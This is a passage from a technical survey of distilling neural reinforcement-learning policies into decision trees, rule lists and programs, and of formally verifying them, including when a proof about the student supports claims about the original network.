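The proof uses a Lyapunov function of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, where P is a matrix (this V is unrelated to the value function above). A solver first chooses P so that V falls along every motion of the linearised system. It then replaces the linear physics with a polynomial of degree five and searches for the largest ρ such that V still falls at every state with V(s) ≤ ρ, except the target itself. The search uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The search took 3.9 seconds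 and gave ρ = 3.75. Another method, which checks small pieces of the state space one by one, ran for over ten minutes and verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the one found by sum-of-squares optimisation.

The calculation uses only the formula in the leaf that contains the target, so Bastani and colleagues take the overlap between the proven region and the states in that leaf. A run must also not cross into the other leaf on its way to the target, because a different formula applies there. To ensure this, it is enough to check that some set of the form V(s) ≤ c contains the starting states and lies wholly inside the leaf, since no run leaves such a set.

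The stable tree's teacher was not a network, and near the target the teacher was already a simple formula that existing tools could check. The tree is therefore not an example of a network's stability carrying over to its student.

### Repair by retraining

Toy Pong was repaired by hand. König and colleagues automate repair with VESPA, a method that trains on the failures the verifier finds. When a box of reachable states leaves the safe region, VESPA traces it back to a point where the policy may still be able to recover (ten steps earlier on cart-pole). It starts half of the new training episodes there, then verifies the new tree. The new tree replaces the old one only if it verifies for at least as many steps.

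On cart-pole, VESPA raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Retraining without the counterexamples reached 85.2 and needed ten rounds to match VESPA's result after two. No tree was verified for all 200 steps, and the average return fell from 496 to 423, probably because training episodes stopped at step 200 while the return counts 500 steps. On mountain-car, retraining without the counterexamples produced a full proof in 46 of 60 attempts, compared with 53 for VESPA, and both methods raised the return.

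VESPA makes no assumption about where the initial tree comes from. If the tree were extracted from a network, retraining would move it further from that network, and the resulting proof would apply only to the retrained tree.

### Charging each action its own cost

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, address the gap between VIPER's weights and the exact loss. Their tree-fitting rule uses the teacher's advantage for every action, so choosing a nearly equal action costs little and choosing a disastrous one costs a lot. The tree minimises

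Σ [−A(s, tree(s)) + α · (1 if tree and teacher disagree in s, otherwise 0)],

summed over states from the teacher's recorded runs. Without the α term, the sum would estimate the lost return if the tree visited the same states as the teacher. A small tree usually doesn't, so the α term keeps it closer to the teacher's actions.

On cart-pole with 31-node trees, the rule without the α term scored 199.2 points, compared with 190.0 for plain imitation and 168.6 for a version of VIPER restricted to the teacher's runs. Across three tasks and six tree sizes, one of the new variants came first in 15 of 18 cases. That count somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the method had four variants and the experimenters chose α by the return it gave. On Atari Pong, the restricted version of VIPER had equivalent fidelity to the new method but scored −7.6, while the new method scored 21.0.

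### Slanted boundaries and groups of trees

An ordinary tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) combines several trees with a linear rule that chooses which tree to use in each state. In one test, a square maze, the best action depends on which side of the diagonal the agent is on. VIPER's tree grew from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while the mixture needed three nodes at every size.

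On cart-pole, the best mixture reduces to a single rule that pushes right if 2.18 × position + 7.22 × velocity + 20.64 × angle + 25.33 × angular velocity is greater than −1, and left otherwise. It chose the same action as the network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6, and both earned the maximum return. On a simulated moon landing, the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215. Both did better than their teacher, which scored 190.9.

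The linear rule normally uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, but SMT solvers handle exponentials badly. If the policy always uses the single most probable tree, the exponentials are unnecessary, because the largest score also has the largest exponential, and the rule reduces to a set of linear inequalities. Vasic and colleagues repeated the ten-step cart-pole proof with the same linearised physics, and every mixture they tried passed. Mixtures of two trees took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds to verify, and mixtures of eight took up to 336 seconds. The slanted boundaries also cut a box into pieces that aren't boxes, so a verifier like the one in VESPA would no longer have the exact intersections it depends on.

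A tree-ensemble policy has a separate set of trees for each action, adds up the scores in each set, and picks the action with the highest total. An ensemble of n trees with L leaves each can divide the state space into as many as Lⁿ regions, so it is much harder to check than a single tree. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues) groups states by which of a chosen list of conditions they satisfy, then uses a solver built for tree ensembles to check whether the policy can move from one group to another. If no chain of possible moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for runs of any length. If a chain exists but no actual run follows it, the method adds conditions and tries again.

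Their ensembles learned from neural teachers and usually matched them closely, except in a logistics task based on an Airbus factory. Verification was faster for the ensembles in all but one comparison, often by orders of magnitude. Several ensembles passed the safety check, some within seconds, while their teacher's check had not finished after 12 hours. This is better evidence than the 2018 Pong verification times, because the same overall method checked both student and teacher, and the property checked was safety.

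The wheeled-robot experiments show that a safety verdict on the teacher implies little about the student. Jain and colleagues distilled ensembles from a network that would drive into a wall, but the ensembles were safe because they rotated instead of moving forward in the last step before the wall. Training did not reward this difference, which Jain and colleagues call a coincidence. A similar accident could make the student of a safe teacher unsafe, as happened from one starting point in toy Pong.

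### Small trees without a neural teacher

If the environment is a finite Markov decision process with known probabilities, a model checker can compute an optimal policy without any learning. The policy is a table with one action per state and may have millions of rows. A program can then search for a small tree that performs nearly as well, and the model checker can compute the tree's exact performance.

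A method that copies a fixed policy can miss a smaller tree that performs nearly as well. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery maze. The optimal policy leaves the maze in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that reproduces it has depth 4. A different policy takes 13.3 steps and fits in a tree of depth 2.

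The tool dtPaynt searches all trees up to a chosen depth. It takes a set of candidate trees and computes the performance of the best policy in a larger class that includes them. If that policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the whole set. Otherwise, an SMT solver checks whether any tree in the set can express the policy, and if none can, the tool splits the set and continues. Given enough time, this finds the best tree within that depth, but most searches in the experiments hit the 20-minute limit. The tool mostly can't handle tasks that need trees deeper than 8, and in one maze the best tree it found closed only 76% of the gap between random and optimal behaviour. It can also shrink an existing tree one part at a time. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 decision nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

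*dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the permitted loss ε in advance. It removes states where the choice of action makes little or no difference, fits a tree to the rest, and merges leaves as long as the model checker Storm confirms that the tree stays within ε of the optimum. In an example with a robot on a hillside, an exact tree has 33 nodes. Removing states where the choice makes no difference cuts it to 21 with no loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success cuts it to five.

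With ε = 0.01, the smallest trees had at most 15 nodes in 30 of 38 benchmarks and only one node in 18. The single-node results are partly due to the benchmarks. For one mutual-exclusion protocol, an older tool had produced a tree of 171,373 nodes, although nearly all of the choices it recorded were irrelevant.

These trees have the most direct guarantees in this section because the model checker evaluates the final tree, and no step depends on resemblance to a teacher. However, the guarantee covers only one starting state and applies to an average or a probability. If the best policy avoids an accident with certainty, a tree within ε = 0.01 of it may still have an accident in 1% of runs. The five-node robot tree is small because it ignores rare situations, which slightly raises the risk of sliding into an obstacle. To preserve a guarantee that accidents never happen, the user would have to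 forbid simplifications that add risk.

### When a tree is checkable but too large to read

A verifier can process thousands of boxes, but a person has to keep the whole policy in mind to predict what it will do. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) argues that extracted trees are often too large for people to understand reliably, and that an interpretable policy must be small enough to read and simulate. There is no agreed limit on size. Kinská and colleagues consider trees of up to 15 nodes explainable. Vasic and colleagues consider depths up to 10 manageable if there are few variables, although a full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 decision nodes.

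Part of the disagreement is about what the reader wants to do with the tree. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves and a depth of at most 16, so anyone can trace a single decision through 16 comparisons or fewer, but hardly anyone could describe the whole strategy. The same is true of the trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, which have about 1,800 to 4,200 decision nodes per drone. Nobody has to read a tree to prove a property of it, but repairing a fault by hand requires reading at least the part around it, as in toy Pong. Noticing that the proved property wasn't the one that mattered also requires reading at least part of the tree.

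Node counts also don't measure how hard each test is to read. The cart-pole rule from MoËT is a single comparison, but its weighted sum of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity is harder to interpret than a threshold on the angle. Sometimes a richer test makes the tree easier to read. For the children's game about picking fruit, Volk and colleagues first obtained a tree with 15 layers, which they describe as "not particularly helpful". They then allowed tests of whether one type of fruit has the most left, and searched for a policy that would fit in a small tree instead of compressing the one Storm had produced. Both changes were necessary, and together they produced, within a minute, a tree that picks whichever fruit is most plentiful.

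## Program synthesis guided by a neural policy

A decision tree can only test its inputs and choose an action. A program can also do arithmetic, remember earlier readings and refer to objects by how they relate to each other, so a short program can express behaviour that would take a very large tree. But good programs are hard to find, because the number of possible programs is enormous and a small edit can change a program's return abruptly. A trained network makes the search easier because it can supply a target action for any state, and the search can score each candidate program by how closely its actions match those targets.

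### Neurally Directed Program Search

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The user first writes a sketch, a grammar that fixes the program's general shape but leaves the details open. The TORCS sketch allowed if–then–else branches that choose among PID controllers, which are standard in engineering. A PID controller outputs a weighted sum of three terms: the current error (how far a sensor reading is from its target), the sum of recent errors (here the last five), and the latest change in the reading. The search had to find the weights, the sensors to read and the conditions for switching between controllers.

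NDPS works as follows:

1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List program templates that fit the sketch, shortest first, and tune their numbers to match the recorded actions. Simulate the closest matches and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, label each reading with the action the network would have taken, and add these pairs to the record.
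4. Generate programs with a similar structure, tune their numbers, and move to the one with the smallest total distance from the network's actions over the whole record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

The search uses distance instead of an agreement rate because steering and acceleration are continuous. Step 3 uses the same remedy as DAgger, and the search failed without this step.

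| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS program | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS program without branches | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without a network | 2:07 | No program |
| NDPS without states from the program's own laps | No program | No program |
| NDPS without a sketch | No program | No program |

"No program" means that twelve hours of search found no program that could finish the race. The harder track therefore required both the network and the human knowledge in the sketch, but the branches made little difference.

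The acceleration program for one track reads only two of the 29 sensors. It holds the engine speed near one target when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and near a slightly lower target otherwise.

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property about the program. The first is smoothness. If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over the last few steps, two consecutive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. The second is a bound on the size of the commands, which they say is not very useful in TORCS because the simulator limits commands to a fixed range anyway. They did not try to prove either property for the network, which they considered too large for the verifiers of the time.

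Neither proof uses a model of the car or the track, so both hold on any track. They don't show that the car stays on the road; the evidence for that is the completed laps.

### The representation gap

The representation gap is the distance between a network and the closest program that the chosen language can express, so more searching can't reduce it. On the harder TORCS track, the program is 49 seconds a lap slower than the network, but the lap times don't show how much of this is due to the gap and how much to the search missing better programs. A richer language narrows the gap but makes the search harder. A later method, PROPEL, instead keeps the network close to what programs can express during training.

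Garrido-Merchán worked out how the gap shrinks for one simple language, ordered lists of rules that compare single variables with fixed thresholds. If the thresholds divide each of d variables into B intervals, they cut the state space into Bᵈ cells, and the program takes a single action in each cell. If the network switches actions at a slanted boundary, the program disagrees with it on some states in every cell the boundary crosses. The boundary crosses about Bᵈ⁻¹ of the Bᵈ cells, so if states are spread evenly, the disagreement rate is on the order of 1/B.

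A disagreement rate of e therefore requires B to be on the order of 1/e, and the boundary then passes through about (1/e)ᵈ⁻¹ cells. Ignoring constant factors, a rate of 1% gives a million such cells with four variables and 10¹⁴ with eight. In the worst case each of these cells needs its own rule, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of variables. One rule can cover many cells if the boundary depends on only a few variables. The lists in the experiments were much shorter than the worst case, and on cart-pole they ranged from nine rules with the coarsest thresholds to about 120 with the finest.

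The gap depends as much on the language as on the network. The NDPS sketch allows conditions on weighted sums of sensor readings, so a single test can express a slanted boundary.

### Rule lists that outperform their teacher

A program that copies its network perfectly also copies the network's mistakes. Garrido-Merchán's method therefore uses the network only to get started and then improves the program directly. It has three stages:

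1. **Extract.** List every state the agent can reach and record the network's most probable action in each.
2. **Induce.** Build an ordered list of rules, one at a time. Each new rule should cover many of the remaining states and match the network's action in most of them, with frequently visited states counting for more. When the program runs, the first rule that applies decides the action.
3. **Expand.** Try adding, reordering or deleting rules, and keep an edit only if it raises the exact expected return by at least a fixed amount τ.

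The result is a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. In the key-and-door task from the discussion of agreement rates, a typical program follows a path to the goal if one is open. Otherwise it picks up the key if the agent is standing on it, walks to the key, opens the door if the agent is next to it and has the key, or walks to the door.

Like the advantage-gap certificate, the third stage needs a finite, fully known environment in which a computer can calculate the return exactly. Each accepted edit then provably improves the program. The process must stop, because after N edits the return has risen by at least N·τ, and it can't exceed the best possible return. No single available edit can improve the final program, though a combination might.

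When the teacher was fully trained, the extracted programs already had the best possible return, 0.812, and needed no edits. When training had stopped early, the extracted programs typically had a return of about 0.60, and in ten of fifteen runs they did worse than the teacher with its actions sampled from its output probabilities. After at most two edits each, all fifteen programs did better than the teacher, and fourteen reached the optimum. Their disagreement with the teacher's most probable actions rose slightly, from 29.2% to 31.5%, so they improved by differing more from the teacher.

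The edited programs also reached the goal with probability exactly 1 within the 120-step limit. In a finite environment, this means that no permitted starting state leads to failure. This probability was calculated on the programs themselves, so the guarantee does not depend on the network.

On cart-pole, the method had no list of reachable states, so it used DAgger and simulated returns, and its rules could only compare variables with thresholds. The rule lists scored lower than VIPER's trees in all fifteen runs, by an average of about 76 points out of 500 across six threshold settings. With the coarsest of these settings, the nine-rule list agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states but scored only about 210. With the finest, the lists scored about 480 and the network scored 490. Garrido-Merchán attributes the loss to the form of the lists, because rules in a list can't share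 tests as branches of a tree can. Thresholds of the kind a tree would choose did not close the gap.

The lists did much better on DoorKey, another key-and-door task, where the rules could refer to objects. All students learned from a network trained on an 8×8 grid, then ran on grids of other sizes without further training. The table shows average returns over the middle half of fifteen runs.

| Policy | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 | Typical size |
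|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| Prolog rules | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| VIPER tree, relations between objects | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| VIPER tree, cell coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

The meaning of a test such as "the agent is in column 5 or higher" depends on the size of the grid, while "a path to the key exists" means the same thing on any grid. Trees that could use the same relations as the rules transferred just as well, so the difference came from the inputs, not from the choice between trees and logic programs. Part of the success also comes from a hand-written search routine that finds the shortest path to the key, door or goal on a grid of any size, so the extraction only had to learn when to head for which object.

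### Training a soft program and rounding it

Another approach is to train the program itself with the methods used for networks. A soft program replaces a hard test such as "angle > 0.1" with a smooth function that might give 60% weight to one branch and 40% to the other. It can also spread weight over several program structures. These methods work because the soft program's behaviour changes gradually with its parameters, as a network's does. After training, rounding keeps the structure with the most weight and turns the smooth tests back into hard ones. The rounded program is a different policy from the soft one, and its return may be much lower.

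In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) measured this loss for an earlier method, π-PRL, and proposed a remedy. Returns in the table are averages over three runs.

| Task | Soft program | After rounding | After more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Simulated runner with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

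On the two robot tasks, the rounded programs didn't recover even with more training. Rounding had deleted branches that the policy relied on, and the remaining structure was too simple to replace them.

Let m be the share of the soft program's structural weight that rounding deletes. Let Δ be the largest difference in value, in any state, between the deleted parts and the parts that take over their weight. From the performance-difference identity, Hu and colleagues derive

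|J(soft) − J(rounded)| ≤ m·Δ/(1 − γ).

DiPRL reduces the deleted share m during training by penalizing the entropy H of the program structure. H measures how widely the weight is spread across structures and is zero when a single structure has all of it. Because m can't exceed H, a nearly discrete program has little left to delete. The penalty adjusts automatically during training, because too strong a penalty early on can lock in a poor program.

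The bound is still weak over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, deleting 1% of the weight could cause a loss as large as Δ. The bound also covers only the deleted structure, not the change from smooth tests to hard ones, which can alter the action near every threshold. A property proved for the soft program would therefore need a new proof after rounding. Hu and colleagues compare returns but don't verify safety properties of the final programs.

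Formula neural networks avoid the final rounding step. Their hidden units compute logical ANDs and ORs of true-or-false inputs, such as "x ≤ 5", and a last layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the results. During training, the network always acts on the hard formulas and uses smooth versions only to compute weight updates. The verifier therefore checks the same policy that is tested.

In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained such students to imitate ordinary neural networks on 26 planning problems. The verifier tried to determine whether any run could reach an unsafe state before the goal. The students in the table took conditions from the planning model as inputs, and the comparison used the student with the best verification result for each problem.

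| Policy | Runs that reach the goal | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Students that copy the chosen action | 82% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Students that copy the score of every action | 57% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The students that copied their teachers' chosen actions performed about as well as the teachers, but nearly all the students with a verdict were unsafe. Most of these faults may already have been present in the teachers, since sampling found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 teachers without a verdict. However, a student does not always inherit its teacher's known fault. In one transport problem, the student was proved safe although its teacher was unsafe.

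Checking the students was often more than ten times faster than checking the teachers, and in one case the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43, although the two needed different solvers. Putrich and colleagues count a policy that goes round in circles forever as safe, so a safe policy isn't necessarily useful. A proof covers the particular student chosen, so choosing the best of many students doesn't weaken it, though it would inflate a test score.

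### Policies written by language models

Language models can write a policy directly in a general-purpose language such as Python. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes this as an alternative to the hand-made languages and sketches that earlier searches needed. But restricting the language also keeps programs verifiable, because unrestricted Python may contain loops and data structures that proof tools can't handle. Asking a language model to write in a restricted language doesn't fully solve this problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that one such method still struggles to make the model follow the language's rules.

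Most of these systems judge programs by running them. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model reads recorded episodes and proposes Python controllers to maximize expected return. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model rewrites a policy's code using feedback on how the last version performed. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code manage the whole process and keeps the program that did best during development. The agent never sees the final evaluation results, so it can't tune the program to them. The final score is therefore a fairer estimate of the average return, but it doesn't rule out rare failures.

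*RE-0* (2026) is closer to distillation, because a stronger model corrects a weaker one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RE-0*, used a language model with 27 billion parameters as the student, which writes code to control a simulated robot. The teacher is a stronger model that also makes mistakes, so the method tests each correction before using it:

1. When the student fails, find the earliest piece of code that seems to have caused the failure.
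2. Ask the teacher for a short replacement.
3. Restore the simulator to its state just before that code. Run the student's version and the teacher's version from there with the same random numbers, and let the student continue afterwards in both cases.
4. Repeat this for at least eight pairs of runs. Accept the replacement only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the average improvement is above zero.
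5. Train the student on the accepted corrections.

The test can reject harmful corrections. One correction from the teacher cut successes from 8 in 16 to 1 in 16, and the method discarded it. On a task in which two arms lift an object together, students trained on corrections that passed the test succeeded in an average of 9.7 of 50 trials, compared with 3.7 for students trained on all proposed corrections.

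Zhang and colleagues call accepted corrections "verified", but this means statistical evidence about one correction in one simulated situation. Their theorem about the retrained student says that, with high probability,

gain in return ≥ measured gain from the corrections − statistical error − C·√ε,

where ε measures how imperfectly the student learned the corrected behaviour and C depends on the episode length, the discounting and the size of the rewards. They don't estimate ε in advance, so the theorem can't show that a particular student has improved. Instead, they measure its success rate again after training.

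That check proved necessary in the main experiment. The first round of training, on corrected runs of the teacher, raised success on the two-arm task from 2 to 38 out of 50 trials. A second round, on corrections to the student's own failures, lowered it to 29, and the method rejected the result. On a wiping task, success rose from 34 to 50 out of 50, but two repeats of the training reached only 33. Even 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%. When moved from simulation to a real robot, the two-arm policy succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials.

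A language model can also propose edits that are checked more strictly. Garrido-Merchán gave Claude three of the faulty key-and-door programs. Claude found that a rule for walking to the key switched off beside the door, which left an agent without the key stuck there. It wrote four edits, all of which passed the exact calculation of return, and the calculation showed that all three programs were now optimal. The automatic search had needed between 57 and 98 calculations per program to reach optimality, while Claude's edits needed one or two. The proof of improvement is equally strong whoever proposes the edit, but it is possible only because the environment is small and fully known.

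### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Several papers report that programs generalize better than networks to situations outside their training. In the NDPS experiments, the programs finished races on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined this claim and found that much of the difference came from how the networks were trained.

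They suspected that the TORCS programs did well on new tracks because they drove more slowly. To test this, they halved the part of the reward that encourages speed and trained new networks. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to finish it, and of those 13, 76% also finished one unfamiliar track and 69% another. Of 15 trained on the harder track, four learned to finish it, and all four also finished both of its test tracks. On one of these, the four networks averaged 2:46 a lap, compared with 3:19 for the program. Training was unreliable, but the networks that succeeded usually generalised.

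In Karel, a grid world, earlier networks had failed when the grid grew from at most 12×12 to 100×100. Some of those networks saw the whole grid, while the programs saw only the cells next to the agent. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view plus its own last action. This network earned a perfect return on the large grid in four of five tasks, compared with two for the programs. The DoorKey results also suggest that generalization doesn't depend on a policy being symbolic, because the neural teacher transferred to other grid sizes as well as the rules did, while the symbolic coordinate trees failed.

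Programs had an advantage by only one measure when the agent had to leave a parking space that was tighter than in training.

| Measure | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
| Share of policies that solved all 100 tighter starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks were slightly better on average, but only programs solved every test. The last row matters more to someone who wants a guarantee about every start, although two successes are little evidence and testing 100 sampled starts is not a proof.

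Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better tests would require something networks find hard to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to visit. They tried mazes with few walls, where following a wall doesn't work. A program search driven by a language model produced breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, which solved both the 20×20 training mazes and 100×100 ones. A network with memory averaged only about 0.1 out of 1 on either size. The comparison is uneven because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. The program also came from a single run. Because the network failed even on its training mazes, the experiment shows that it couldn't learn the task but provides little evidence about how well it would have generalised.

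## Reasoning from a verified student back to its network

A proof about an extracted tree or program covers only that tree or program. Some researchers nevertheless use it as evidence about the network, often because they want to keep running the network. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The student has the property in a model of the environment.
2. The student agrees with the network.
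3. Therefore the network has the property in the real environment.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises as they stand. "Agrees" usually means a high agreement rate, which is too weak to establish most properties, and neither premise connects the model to the real environment.

### Testing each step

The first premise is usually the most secure because a proof tool establishes it. But the tool checks a translation of the student into its own input language. If the translation simplifies the student or adds random noise, the proof applies to the translated version.

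When the student and the network agree less than 100% of the time, a proof about one can't support a claim about every run of the other. If we swap the roles in the corridor example, the student always walks left and provably never falls, but the network steps into the pit from cell 8. The same mismatch occurred in the wheeled-robot experiments of Jain and colleagues, where the ensembles were safe but their network was not.

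A weaker, probabilistic conclusion does follow. The T·e bound on added risk applies in both directions, so the network's chance of failing within T steps exceeds the student's by at most T·e, where e is the rate at which the two disagree.

That still leaves the step from the model to the real environment. If the model leaves out a delay in a robot's motors, for example, a policy can be safe in the model and crash in reality, even if the student is an exact copy of the network. The full argument therefore needs two error terms:

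Pr(network fails in reality) ≤ Pr(student fails in the model) + T·e + m.

Here e is the disagreement rate in the real environment, and m is the maximum amount by which the student's risk there can exceed its risk in the model. Verifying the student gives only the first term on the right-hand side.

### The multi-drone study

Farooq and Iqbal apply this argument to a team of drones in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026). In their main experiment, five simulated drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. Neural networks choose the moves and the messages.

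The method has four stages:

1. Convert each drone's observations into 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages it has received.
2. Fit a decision tree for each drone to 100,000 recorded decisions, and measure agreement on another 20,000.
3. Translate the trees into a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM.
4. Check 18 properties of the model, which cover safety, progress towards the targets and cooperation.

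The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of the held-out decisions. Agreement fell to 78.2% without the features, when the trees used only the 14 raw observations.

A model of all five drones together would be too large, so the tool computes the collision probability for each of the ten pairs and adds them up. If the ten probabilities are correct, the sum can't be lower than the chance that at least one pair collides. When the tool checks a pair, it replaces the other drones with random processes whose behaviour Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 recorded episodes.

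Sixteen of the 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The other two failed because the drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%, and took on different roles in 68.8%, below the required 75%. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results for six properties.

| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Simulated networks | Gap in percentage points, with stated 95% margin |
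|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 ± 0.09 |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 ± 0.26 |
| Drones always keep their minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 ± 0.29 |
| Team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 ± 0.25 |
| Team captures all targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 ± 0.98 |
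| Drones coordinate a capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 ± 0.68 |

The three safety results are within 0.6 points of each other. The paper describes these gaps as within the 95% confidence intervals, but every gap in the table is larger than its stated margin. The tree model and the networks therefore seem to differ measurably, although rounding could explain the collision row. The networks did better than the tree model on all six properties, so the errors were conservative here, but the method doesn't ensure that they always will be.

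### Why the drone result rests on simulation

Farooq and Iqbal state the T·e bound and apply it to their own figures. With 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps, it allows an added risk of 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is above 1, so they call the bound vacuous. For the bound to keep the total within the 1% limit, starting from the tree model's 0.3%, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.7%/200 = 0.0035%, one six-hundredth of the rate they measured.

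Even a bound of 4.2 is too low for a team. Each drone has its own tree, and the team's run can leave the predicted path as soon as any one drone disagrees with its tree. With five drones, at least one could disagree in up to 10.5% of steps, which raises the bound to 21.

The 0.3% is also an estimate. To represent the networks' departures from the trees, the PRISM model makes each drone take a random other action some of the time, at a rate that depends on the leaf of the tree. A real network's departures may not be random, and could all occur in one situation, such as when two drones meet head-on. Farooq and Iqbal say they don't claim this noise model is "formally conservative". When they removed the noise, the collision estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.25%, but this doesn't show how errors concentrated in one situation would affect it.

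The random processes that stand in for the other drones add further error. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the paper allows an error of 0.08 percentage points for each pair, or 1.68 points in total. It then concludes that the total risk is still well below the 1% limit. This is an arithmetic mistake, because 1.68 points alone exceeds the limit, and adding the estimated collision risk of 0.41% gives about 2.1%. The same calculation for five drones gives 0.3% + 10 × 0.08% = 1.1%, which is also over the limit. The 0.08 figure is how much the collision estimate changed when the number of recorded episodes was halved, not a proven maximum.

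The evidence about the networks therefore comes from simulating them. About 20 collisions in 10,000 independent episodes would put the collision rate below 0.4% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the extracted trees, and it applies only to the simulated grid with random starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the risk could differ for drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary.

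They also explain why the safety gaps might be small. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded regions, where at least three other drones were in communication range. This explanation is plausible, but a disagreement far from other drones can still put a drone on a path to a later collision.

As a next step, they propose replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges that contain the true values with 99% confidence, which they expect to raise the collision bound to about 0.8%. This change would make the tree model more trustworthy, but the T·e term would still be too large to guarantee anything about the networks.

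### Learning a small model with a measured error

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method for environments with continuous states and unknown physics, where no one has a model to check. The method learns a small model from runs of the network, then bounds how far that model can be from the real environment.

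The ideal is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "crashed") and the same rewards, and if each action is equally likely to lead from either one into any given group of bisimilar states. Suppose a warehouse robot can be in an aisle, on a ramp, or crashed. If the risk of a crash is 1% per step both in the aisle and on the ramp, those two states are bisimilar as far as crashes are concerned. A model can merge them into a single "working" state with a 1% risk per step without changing any answer about crashes.

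If the risk is 1% in the aisle and 3% on the ramp, the two states are no longer bisimilar. A merged state with a risk of 2% is then wrong by one percentage point in both places. The transition loss L is the average of this error over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. The error at each state is the largest difference, over all sets of merged states, between the true probability that the next state falls in the set and the model's probability. Here L is 1%.

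The method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on runs of the original network. The encoder turns each real state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, so the small model has between 512 and 65,536 states. Training also produces the transition probabilities between these states and a distilled policy that chooses an action from the bits alone. A model checker can then compute the distilled policy's probability of failure in the small model.

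Let x be the average gap between this probability and the true one, over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. After one step, an error of L in the next state's probabilities changes the result by at most L, because the quantities involved lie between 0 and 1. From the next state onwards, the average gap is x again. With a discount factor γ, this gives x ≤ γ(L + x), and therefore

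x ≤ γ·L/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times L. A transition loss of 1% therefore gives a bound of 0.99, which is almost useless because the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1. To guarantee an average gap of about 1%, L has to be about 0.01%. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, as in the robot example. If the robot is equally likely to continue in the aisle or on the ramp after each step without a crash, the merged model gives a discounted crash probability of 0.664, and the true values are 0.661 and 0.668.

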